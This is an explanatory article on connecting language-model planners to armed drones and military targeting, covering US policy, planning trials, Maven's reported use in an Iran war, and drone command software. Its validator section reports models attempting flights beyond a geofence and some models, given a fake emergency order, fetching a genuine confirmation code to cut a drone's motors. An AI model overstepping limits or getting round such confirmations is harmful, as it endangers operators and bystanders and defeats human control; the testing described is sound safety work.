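# Connecting AI planning systems directly to drone swarms and fighter jets: technical feasibility and the case against it

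## What does it mean to connect a planning AI to weapons?

A planning AI, or planner, is a generative model, together with the software around it, that turns a commander's aim into a military plan. Connecting one to weapons means letting software send the plan's orders to armed drones or combat aircraft, instead of having staff officers write them out and pass them on. Analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an independent American group that studies technology and national security, discussed the idea in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. They considered whether a model that could write a complete operational plan could also carry it out by sending orders directly to a swarm of combat drones. Justin Lynch, a former Army officer who headed SCSP's defence studies, called this technologically conceivable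 but a terrible idea, in the reporter's paraphrase. His colleague Ylber Bajraktari, who had worked for years in the Defense Department, said that the technology for automated execution was "not there".

Bajraktari accepted that a chatbot's output could trigger actions in other systems. He pointed out that a chatbot could already plan a week of school lunches and, with a little more programming, could order the groceries from a delivery service. His objection concerned the engineering of 2023, which later work can improve on. Lynch's objection is more fundamental because it applies even to a connection that works exactly as built. He warned that the model may misunderstand an instruction while sincerely trying to help, a danger he compared with the murder of Thomas Becket.

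SCSP sorted the military and intelligence uses of generative AI into three tiers. The simplest is content generation, in which a chatbot adapted to official material summarises secret intelligence reports or logistics inventories. The second is automated orchestration, in which the model calls up the right databases and analytic tools for its user. Lynch recalled tactical operations centres where staff had hundreds of such tools but time to learn only a few. The most ambitious tier is agentic AI, in which the model may go from recommending tasks to executing them under strict controls. In SCSP's modest examples of this tier, the model might organise supply convoys or direct other AI systems to fill gaps in its data. The analysts did not go as far as lethal swarms. They also wanted a knowledgeable person to check every plan, and argued that this would still save time because checking a draft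 is quicker than writing one.

In the interview, analysts from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) ruled out a direct link to lethal swarms, but the memo behind it, *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, left room for something fairly close to one. SCSP recommended generative AI chiefly as a "cognitive co-pilot", an aid to human decisions. It also proposed a platform that would break a user's request into tasks and complete them "semi-autonomously or autonomously", and wrote that generative AI could orchestrate new attacks or defences with minimal human intervention. SCSP did not specify which weapons, if any, those attacks would involve.

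### From a sentence to a flying drone

These planners run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including plans and machine-readable instructions. A military staff can use one to turn a broad request in plain English into a detailed checklist of specific tasks, which is already close to a set of orders. Lynch's view in 2023 was that the model does not understand the tasks and can write the list only because its training data contained so many similar ones.

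Military staffs usually draft several courses of action, each a possible way of carrying out the mission, and compare them before the commander chooses one. SCSP thought models could help with this even if their proposals were unoriginal, because planners would at least see a wider range of options.

For drones, the output can be numbers instead of prose. *SkySim* (2026) describes a simulator in which people control small groups of drones in ordinary language. In an example with three drones, the model receives standing instructions (the number of drones, the answer format and a minimum height of half a metre), each drone's current position, and the user's command to form a triangle around the centre. It returns target coordinates for each drone but does not set throttle or pitch. If the answer comes too late or in the wrong format, the drones hold the position of the previous command. This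 safeguard would not catch a correctly formatted list that puts the triangle in the wrong place.

Larger missions follow the same pattern. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turned a single plain-language instruction into a reconnaissance flight by several drones, and the swarm found the incident it was looking for in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. By October 2026, then, a model could turn one sentence into a coordinated search in simulation, which is a good part of what Bajraktari had found missing. The researchers have not yet compared this method with planning the waypoints by hand, so the result does not show that the model does better than a trained operator.

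The drones in these experiments form a swarm, which means that they coordinate with one another. A hundred drones with a hundred separate pilots are not a swarm, however many of them fill the sky. Each vehicle also has some onboard autonomy: software that flies it, navigates and recognises objects without a link to a person. Between the commander and the vehicles sits an orchestrator, the software that turns the commander's order into tasks for many uncrewed vehicles and follows their progress. (SCSP's "automated orchestration" meant something else, the coordination of databases and office tools.)

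The US military is paying for such orchestrators. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a $100 million prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent, given by speech, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who leads the DAWG, told Defense One (2026) that people should be able to direct drones the way they already command troops, by stating their desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

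An order in that form doesn't specify which vehicle goes where and when, so someone or something has to work that out. Breaking Defense (2026) identified turning a short command into a detailed plan for several drones as a likely technical difficulty of the challenge. Software that can do this is doing a planner's work. As the orchestrator takes on more of the planning, a direct connection between planning and weapons could therefore come about without anyone deciding to connect a staff planning tool to a swarm.

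### Who selects the target

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A planner can affect this chain early, by deciding where drones look, or late, by assigning one of them to attack. US policy focuses on one step, the selection of the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it may still track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on its own.

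The definition depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group." A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but all tanks of a certain model do not, so a drone instructed to destroy any tank of that model it meets would be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary from July 2026, describes a borderline case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. A person selected the formation, but it is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

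People outside the Pentagon more often speak of a human "in" or "on" the loop. A person in the loop must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. According to Just Security, the first roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and the second is closest to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) rejected as a myth the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop. He ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive during its revision. The phrase did not even appear in the policy before that revision, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS.

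Labels are an unreliable guide to what a system does. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes its system as "human-on-the-loop", yet a person must validate the model's plan before any drone acts, which is what most people mean by in the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, although Just Security reports that the drone can run a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to engage each target the drone found. The same machine can fall into either category, depending on the rules its users adopt.

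The official definitions given here date from 2023 and may be about to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

### Four degrees of connection

The following unofficial scale, created for this reference, describes how far a planner's output travels before a person has to act. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't cover this, because they describe how a person supervises a weapon.

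| Degree of connection | What happens to the plan | What a person does | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | The planner writes a proposal | Staff turn it into orders and operators enter them | No order goes out |
| 2. Translation of an approved order | Software converts the order into drone commands | Approves each order before it goes out | No order goes out |
| 3. Dispatch under a human veto | The planner sends tasks to the drones | Watches and can stop a task | The task goes ahead |
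| 4. Dispatch and replanning with no human step | The planner sends tasks and revises them | Sets the aim at the start | The task goes ahead |

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical mission where a commander has three drones to find a mobile missile launcher hidden in a wood, a quarry or a village.

At degree 1, the planner produces a page of text that assigns drone 1 to the wood, drone 2 to the quarry and drone 3 to the village, with search heights and a time to return. A staff officer compares this with another course of action, in which all three drones sweep the areas one after another, and the commander picks the first. Operators then type in the waypoints. If drone 3 turns back with a low battery, the staff can ask the planner for a new proposal, but operators have to type that in too.

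Most of this typing disappears at degree 2, because software translates the commander's approved order into coordinates. A validator, which is conventional software, blocks any command that breaks fixed limits such as a minimum height or a boundary line. After the drones take off, drone 3's battery trouble now produces a new draft order, which waits on a screen until the commander approves it. The search-and-rescue system, which requires human validation, belongs here. A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center that planners use AI to produce and send out all the orders that follow from a plan would also belong here, provided a person still approved each order. Its supporters expect this to save hundreds of hours of staff work in every planning cycle.

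With degree 3, the commander states the aim and the planner sends the drones off at once, while an officer watches the tasks appear. When drone 3 turns back, the planner reassigns drone 1 from the wood to the village, and drone 1 goes there unless the officer intervenes. Civilian researchers have built much of the technology for this. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a language model runs a swarm in a continuous cycle. It takes in the drones' current state, calls software tools to direct them and observes the result, within guardrails that operate during the flight. The researchers tried six models on four kinds of mission and found that well-defined tools were essential for reliable long runs. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with formal rules about the order of tasks, and a person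 oversees the mission as it unfolds. The researchers tested the planning but assumed that the drones would reliably carry out each action, which is optimistic for a battlefield.

At degree 4, the watching officer no longer takes part. The planner moves drone 1 to the village, and when drone 2's camera picks up a shape like a launcher in the quarry, the planner sends the other two drones to look. If the shape is a crane and the drones are unarmed, the commander has lost some time, but if the drones are armed and the planner is also allowed to assign strikes, the same mistake ends in an attack on the crane and anyone near it.

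### Why most disputes concern the move from degree 2 to degree 3

Moving from advice to translation changes who does the clerical work. Software can mistranslate an order and a tired officer can approve a bad one, but every order still needs a person's consent. Moving from degree 2 to degree 3 reverses the default. If an officer is asleep, overloaded or out of radio contact, the mission waits at degree 2 but continues at degree 3.

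The US definitions also draw the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous armed drones at this point. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even when an operator can override it. Such a weapon is therefore already autonomous at degree 3, where an operator has a veto, and removing the veto at degree 4 does not change its category.

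How this applies to a planner is less settled. Suppose a planner assigns each drone a target, and the drone attacks only that target. The drone alone looks semi-autonomous. But the directive defines an operator as a person, so no operator has selected the target, and the planner and drone together look like an autonomous weapon. That reading depends on counting the planner as part of the weapon system, and the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Just Security likewise concludes that it is unclear where "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and execute actions in several steps, fits in the Pentagon's categories.

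A direct connection starts to appeal to militaries at the same step. One officer can approve new orders for three drones without much delay. But 300 drones may each need a new task every few minutes, so approvals pile up and the wait cancels out the time the planner saved. Supporters of degree 3 want the officer to step in only when something looks wrong. Opponents doubt that someone watching hundreds of tasks go by will notice the wrong one in time. If they are right, degree 3 is in practice the same as degree 4, even though an officer is watching. Losing the radio link also turns degree 3 into degree 4, unless the designers make the drones wait when they lose contact.

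Degree 2 can be more dangerous than degree 3, though. A commander can approve an order so broad, such as to search all three areas and destroy any launcher found there, that the approval does little to limit what the drones will attack. An unarmed search at degree 3 inside a fenced training ground is plainly less dangerous. A system can also operate at different degrees for different tasks. In the search for the launcher, the planner could move the drones under a veto (degree 3) but wait for a person's approval before any strike (degree 2). The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a planner running a fleet of unarmed scouts at degree 4.

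## Can a language model write a military plan fit to act on?

Connecting an AI planner to weapons in any way that goes beyond advice depends on the quality of the plans it sends. AI tools can now draft courses of action in seconds, and in one US Air Force experiment the best tool's drafts were rated far above those of human staff. But these plans were meant for people to read and finish, and the published trials with real staffs do not show that a force could safely act on such a plan without reading it.

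### COA-GPT, an early planner

COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built at the US Army Research Laboratory, is one of the best-documented military planning systems. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The design is still worth studying because it covers every step from a written mission to moving units, though only inside a computer game.

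The researchers supplied all the mission information in the prompt and did not retrain the model. The prompt opens with a statement that the model assists military commanders. It covers doctrine in only three short points, which list six forms of manoeuvre (envelopment and flank attack, for example), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.

The prompt then states the mission, which is to cross a river from west to east, destroy the hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. A few lines on the terrain give the names and coordinates of four bridges. Finally, the prompt lists every unit on both sides, with its identification number, type and position. The friendly force has 16 units, mostly tanks, and the enemy has 17, mostly mechanised infantry. One version of the system also received a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.

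The model answers in JSON, a text format that software can read. Each plan has a name, a short argument that the plan is feasible and worth its risks, and one command for every friendly unit. The only two kinds of command are to move to a point, attacking whatever the unit meets on the way, and to attack a particular enemy unit.

The commander sees the plan as arrows on a map, with a summary beside it, and types comments that the model uses to write a new version. For the experiment, the researchers gave every plan the same two comments. The first was to attack the enemy's aviation with both aviation units. The second was to reserve one bridge for the scout unit and send the remaining ground forces in two groups towards the enemy artillery. This made the results comparable, but nobody was reacting to the faults of a particular plan.

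Once a person has approved the plan, ordinary software converts its commands into instructions for *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game. The laboratory had adjusted the game's units to resemble army units in speed, range and strength. Each unit then follows its single command until the battle ends or a new plan arrives. This arrangement is degree 2 of the scale.

### How well it scored, and what a game leaves out

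Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and played each plan ten times. A side earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each of its units destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

They compared COA-GPT's results with those of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error. The best of these earlier algorithms had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than all of them, even before it received any comments. The version with the satellite image matched them at first and moved ahead after the comments. A human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard, did best. The top version of COA-GPT had an average score 3.4% lower.

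Casualties differed more than that small gap suggests. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the learning algorithms did, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. The researchers suggest this is because COA-GPT gave orders only at the start, whereas the human and the algorithms could adjust theirs throughout the battle. The scoring also reduces the effect of heavy losses, since destroying one enemy unit makes up for losing a friendly one.

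The game made planning easier in other ways. The model knew where every enemy unit was, which no real staff can count on. The enemy held fixed defensive positions, flew a fixed patrol and never tried to deceive anyone. Because the game is mostly deterministic, replaying a plan ten times adds little evidence, and each version's result rests on five plans for one map. The score also doesn't account for civilians, supplies or the risk of widening a war. The experiment does show that a language model could write a complete set of machine-readable orders coherent enough to win points.

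### Later designs

More recent work gives the language model a smaller part in a larger system. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) describes a South Korean design that follows the stages of military planning and uses whichever technique seems to suit each one. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the unit's tasks. Image-recognition software handles pictures and video, simple rules cover the general survey of the battlefield, and a simulation tests possible plans against the enemy's likely ones. The system then recommends a plan to the commander and gives the reasons for it.

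This design drops COA-GPT's assumption that the enemy's positions are known. A generative model estimates where unseen units are likely to be, using the enemy's doctrine, the terrain and the units that observers have found. The map shows confirmed units with solid outlines and estimated ones with dashed outlines, so a staff officer can tell them apart at a glance. If the plan goes straight to drones, though, the data must also mark which units are estimates, or an aircraft may set off to attack a unit that nobody has confirmed is there.

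Park and colleagues have proposed this system but not tested it. They are confident that current AI can generate all possible courses of action if it has good data. But they consider fully autonomous decision-making a significant challenge and want commanders to keep the final authority. They also warn that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature other countries' AI planning systems are.

That warning applies to China, where most of what outsiders know comes from press reports of researchers' own claims. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a People's Liberation Army university had connected a military AI system to commercial language models, including Baidu's Ernie, and asked for predictions of American moves in a simulated campaign modelled on Libya in 2011. Baidu denied any involvement. In October 2025 Reuters reported a claim from Xi'an Technological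 University that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Those times don't measure the quality of the assessments.

### Kalkar Sky: an air plan in 30 seconds

NATO tried an AI planner in a working headquarters before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 its transformation command started a study, led by the German Air Force, of how AI could help plan air operations. The study focused on composite air operations, in which different types of aircraft fly a mission together, because these required the most work from planners.

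The trial took place in February 2022 during Kalkar Sky, a computer-assisted exercise to certify a German air headquarters. Meeuwissen (2025) recounts in *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2* that the AI agent had learned from thousands of practice scenarios, but he does not describe it as a language model. It matched aircraft and weapons to targets and chose routes, taking enemy forces into account. The commander could choose between its proposals and those of the human planners, who had worked from the same data.

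The agent could produce a limited air plan within 30 seconds. The plan attacked only known targets and did not have to deal with night flying or bad weather. Human planners would still have to add timings, scheduling and coordination with other missions. Meeuwissen, a Belgian officer who worked at a NATO air power centre, judged the agent successful but stressed that the test was very small. He reported no figures on how many of its plans would have worked.

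He also pointed out that faster drafting can shorten only part of the process. A NATO air headquarters takes 72 hours to produce and carry out its daily tasking order, which lists every unit's tasks, times and locations. Much of that time is there to give units notice and let the staff plan the use of munitions and aircraft days ahead, so AI cannot shorten it.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

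The US Air Force has run the largest publicly reported series of such trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, software developers and military staff spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building and testing tools for one part of battle management. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined several of these parts.

| Experiment | Task | AI result | Human result | Reported quality |
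|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Supporting staff decisions | About seven times faster | Baseline | No more mistakes than humans |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Accuracy "on par", but some options not viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Full courses of action | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for humans |
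| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning steps in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking | Analysis still under way when reported |

The Air Force has not named the companies behind the DASH-3 tools or made clear in its accounts how many used language models. The results are therefore evidence about AI planning in general more than about language models.

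The DASH-2 figures show that output can quickly exceed what anyone could read. According to Henley, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account that includes these figures, also mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%. If 70% of a batch of 6,000 recommendations were valid, 1,800 would be invalid.

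Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, was more cautious than the press release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that he told journalists the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy. The weapon otherwise suited the target, so only someone who knew both the sensor and the forecast would notice the problem. Gen. Claude partly blamed the two-week development period and expected later versions to take such factors into account. He still wanted a human to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

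### What the 97% figure means

DASH-3 produced the most striking result in favour of AI planners. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. Evaluators considered 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human ones. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the project, said his team saw no hallucinations (confident but false output).

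His own caveats, given in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), weaken the comparison considerably. The figure of 48% comes from staff whom the organisers had deliberately taken outside their normal training and put under time pressure. Most had experience of air operations but now also had to handle problems at sea and in the electromagnetic spectrum. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and often forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool, meanwhile, had carefully reworked the spreadsheets and written guidance so that its software could use them.

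The simulation also could not fully include weather, so human organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand, Henley explained in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's breakdown of battle management, generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. Small errors add up over that many steps. If software carried out all 13, got each one right 97% of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. This is only an illustration, because real steps would differ in difficulty and some mistakes would be harmless.

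MASH began to join the steps. One tool recommended an action against a target, another ranked the available weapons or other capabilities, and a third added the supporting forces the mission would need. An "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Unlike the orchestrators in the Pentagon's drone competition, it did not direct vehicles. Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The operators also had to look for weaknesses in the tools' logic, and they kept control of the final decisions.

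Another DASH round followed in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the Air Force designed the programme so that successful tools could move to the classified networks that staff use in real operations. The article gives no new figures on how many plans were viable.

### Maven and the war with Iran

While the Air Force was still experimenting, an AI system called the Maven Smart System was already helping to plan strikes in a war. The system, made by the American company Palantir, collects satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one digital map and helps staff choose and attack targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. By March 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or function) was using it, according to Bloomberg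 Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable, long-term funding. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), he said this would give commanders the command-and-control system they need to win wars. The Pentagon had until the end of September to complete the change.

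Maven uses language models for only some of its work, but they let staff question it in ordinary language. At the start of the war, it used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarised newspaper reports on Claude's role. According to the Washington Post, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that Palantir's software also recommended weapons based on stocks and past performance, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. These reports do not clearly separate Claude's work from that of the rest of Maven.

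The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). These counts show that planning was fast, but not how often the system was right. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war.

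Claude's place in Maven was already in doubt by then. Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration had announced a ban on Anthropic's products after a dispute over fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out, and Google, OpenAI and xAI were possible replacements. It is unclear which model Maven uses now.

### Who stood between the software and the strike

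In the available accounts, people stand between Maven's output and an attack. A Pentagon official showed in a public demonstration how Maven turns a detected threat into options for a commander. Humans also made the decision to fire, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Of the four degrees of connection, the reported use of Claude looks like degree 1, advice to a human staff. It might count as degree 2 if software carried approved coordinates to the weapons, but that is unclear from the accounts.

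More importantly, they do not say how long anyone spent on each target, how many suggestions the staff rejected, or whether anyone compared the coordinates with recent images. The number of reviewers is also uncertain. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian report that draws on American newspapers, says that about 20 people could do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. This may be much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might spot a mistake.

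One strike early in the war illustrates such a mistake. A missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed more than 165 people, most of them pupils. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile was probably responsible, and people familiar with its findings said the target coordinates were out of date. The school had once been part of the neighbouring military site, but satellite images show the two had been separate since about 2017. The published findings do not establish whether Maven or Claude proposed the target, so the strike is not proof of an AI error, but it does show that outdated records can make a civilian site look like a valid target.

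Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Evidence that Maven has made targeting safer is also lacking. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no sign that Maven's early use in Somalia, before language models, had reduced civilian harm.

### A plan to read and a plan to run

A person who reads a plan can also fix it. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the AI's proposals as "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. They were useful because trained officers could complete them. If a system sends a plan straight to drones, nobody can fix it first, so the plan must be complete, correct in every detail and still up to date when the drones act on it.

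COA-GPT's prompt contains a small example of the difference. It permits two commands, but the sample plan that shows the model how to format its answer uses a third, a simple move order for an infantry unit. The next line is for an aviation unit, but its command uses the infantry unit's number. A human reader would probably see a sensible plan in which the infantry moves and the aircraft attacks. Software that followed the lines literally would have no command matching the move order, and would then send the infantry to attack the aircraft's target. The mistake did no obvious harm in the experiment, and a validator could easily catch it by checking command names and unit numbers.

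The error of choosing an infrared weapon in cloudy weather is harder to catch. Every entry in that plan could be correctly formatted, so a validator would block it only if it had a current forecast and a rule about sensors and clouds. The old coordinates in Minab would also pass a format check. They might get past a human reviewer who had no newer image or no time to look at one, so a person's approval does not make a plan fit to act on either.

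Human staffs also make bad plans, and in DASH-3 they made far more of them than the best tool did. That is a good reason to use such a tool for drafting, but a weaker reason to stop reading the drafts, because even a low error rate matters at high speed. CSIS estimated that the Iran campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If 3% of the plans for those targets were unsound, as in the best DASH-3 result, nine to 15 faulty plans would go out every day unless someone caught them.

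## How does a written plan become commands that drones carry out?

Seven layers lie between a commander's request and a drone's motors. Only the layer that turns the request into a list of tasks needs a language model. Conventional software does nearly all the rest, and much of it is older than ChatGPT. The fullest public account of how language models and this software work together is civilian. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that connects language models from many companies to any drone that uses MAVLink, the usual message standard for open-source drones. Ramos Silva and Burke first published the design in January 2026 and later tested it in more than a thousand simulated flights and a few dozen real ones.

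| Layer | What enters | What leaves | How fast it must run | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's words | An aim | A spoken, typed or drawn request | Minutes | A person |
| Task list | The request, a map and the drones' state | Tasks in a fixed format | Seconds | Language model |
| Validator | A proposed task or command | The same command, or a refusal with a reason | Milliseconds | Conventional software |
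| Allocation | Permitted tasks and travel times | A task for each drone | About a second | Conventional software |
| Message standard | A command for one drone | A radio message, then an acknowledgement | A fraction of a second | Conventional software |
| Onboard autonomy | A destination and sensor data | A route, speeds and detected objects | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Conventional software and small recognition models |
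| Flight controller | A desired position or speed | Motor settings | Hundreds of times a second | Conventional software |

In practice, these steps don't always run in strict order. A validator can't check whether a drone has enough battery for a task until the software has chosen the drone, so the validator has to run again after the allocation.

### From a request to a task list

Suppose a mountain-rescue commander has three unarmed drones, A, B and C, and three areas to search. A witness saw the missing walker in area 1, so the commander asks for a 15-minute search there and a three-minute pass over each of the other two. The language model receives this request, a map and the drones' positions. It returns three entries in a fixed format, each with an area, a search time and a height.

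Developers can use the model once, as a translator, or run it in a loop during the flight, as in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*. Of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, 12 used the model only once per instruction. Only three ran a loop in which the model chose from a defined set of actions, and they did so only in simulation. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) ranks such designs on five levels, from a model that only interprets requests to one that serves as the autopilot, and places its own system at the lowest level. Ramos Silva and Burke place theirs at the fourth, where the model sends flight commands to a real aircraft while a human safety pilot stands by.

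The loop uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. The drone server publishes a list of 98 tools, which are actions such as taking off, flying to a point or reading the battery level. An ordinary program, the host application, sends this list and the commander's request to the model. The model returns the name of a tool and the values to use. The host application forwards this call to the server and sends the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the model marks the mission as finished.

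Because the model only exchanges text with the host application, developers can swap in a different model without changing anything on the drone's side. Eleven models from four companies flew the same missions this way, counting one model twice because it flew with its reasoning mode on and off.

The British arms company BAE Systems describes a similar arrangement for its own drone controller in *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025). According to the company, the model can call only the functions that a drone already has, such as take-off, search and hover, and has no access to the drone's geofencing and collision avoidance.

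*Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes splitting the AI's work into three parts. The first interprets the operator's words, the second searches the video for the object they refer to, and the third assigns each drone its own position. A person can inspect the result of each part before any command goes out. If an order to follow a red car goes wrong, the operator can see whether the software misread the sentence, tracked the wrong car or misplaced the drone. The design adds delay, and an early mistake can carry through to the later parts. Krishnan and Ting have not tested it.

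### Checking each command

Ramos Silva and Burke designed their validator to treat the model as an "untrusted commander" that may be mistaken or may have read a malicious instruction. For every tool call, the software checks that the caller has permission, the drone is in a suitable state, height and speed are within bounds, and the destination is inside a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map. Especially dangerous actions, such as cutting the motors, also require a one-time confirmation code. If the software itself fails, it blocks the command. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, so leaving them out would save no useful time.

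In 110 simulated trials, the researchers asked the models to fly a drone 50 kilometres north, far beyond the geofence. The models declined 48 times and tried 62 times, and the geofence stopped every attempt. The server also responded as intended to all 29 cases in a separate set of attacks and errors, but the researchers wrote those cases themselves and did not bring in an outside team.

The confirmation codes were less dependable. In another test, the models received a fake emergency order to cut the motors, with a made-up authorisation code. The server rejected every made-up code, but some models then requested a genuine one, received it in the server's reply and used it to cut the simulated drone's motors. Grok 4.20 cut the motors in all ten trials with reasoning off and refused in all ten with reasoning on. Reasoning is not a reliable safeguard, though, because a Qwen reasoning model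 also completed the confirmation in a smaller test. Ramos Silva and Burke concluded that the confirmation should go through a separate channel that the model cannot write to, but they have not built one yet.

Validators can also contain mistakes. One software library's documentation said it gave the remaining battery as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with one autopilot it returned a percentage. A rule to send the drone home at 0.25 would never have worked, because even a nearly empty battery would read as 5. The researchers also found that they had mixed up different ways of measuring altitude five times in their code. Each time, an order to fly 20 metres above the launch point became an order to fly underground. They fixed both problems.

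### Which drone goes where

Once the tasks have passed the first checks, software decides which drone takes which one. In the rescue example, the drones need this many minutes to reach each area:

| Drone | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A simple rule is to keep choosing the shortest remaining trip. This sends A to area 1 (4 minutes) and C to area 3 (7 minutes), which leaves B with area 2 (9 minutes), for a total of 20 minutes. The best assignment swaps A and B, which lengthens A's trip from 4 to 5 minutes but shortens B's from 9 to 5, for a total of 17.

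Three drones and three areas allow only six assignments, so a person could compare them on paper. Ten drones and ten areas allow more than 3.6 million, but standard algorithms can find the best one without trying them all.

The best assignment also depends on the aim. The 17-minute plan has every drone in place after 7 minutes instead of 9, but a drone reaches area 1, where the witness saw the walker, after 5 minutes instead of 4. A commander who cares most about area 1 could reasonably prefer the 20-minute plan. *UAV-SwarmAgent* instead keeps the longest route as short as possible, because its missions end when the last drone returns.

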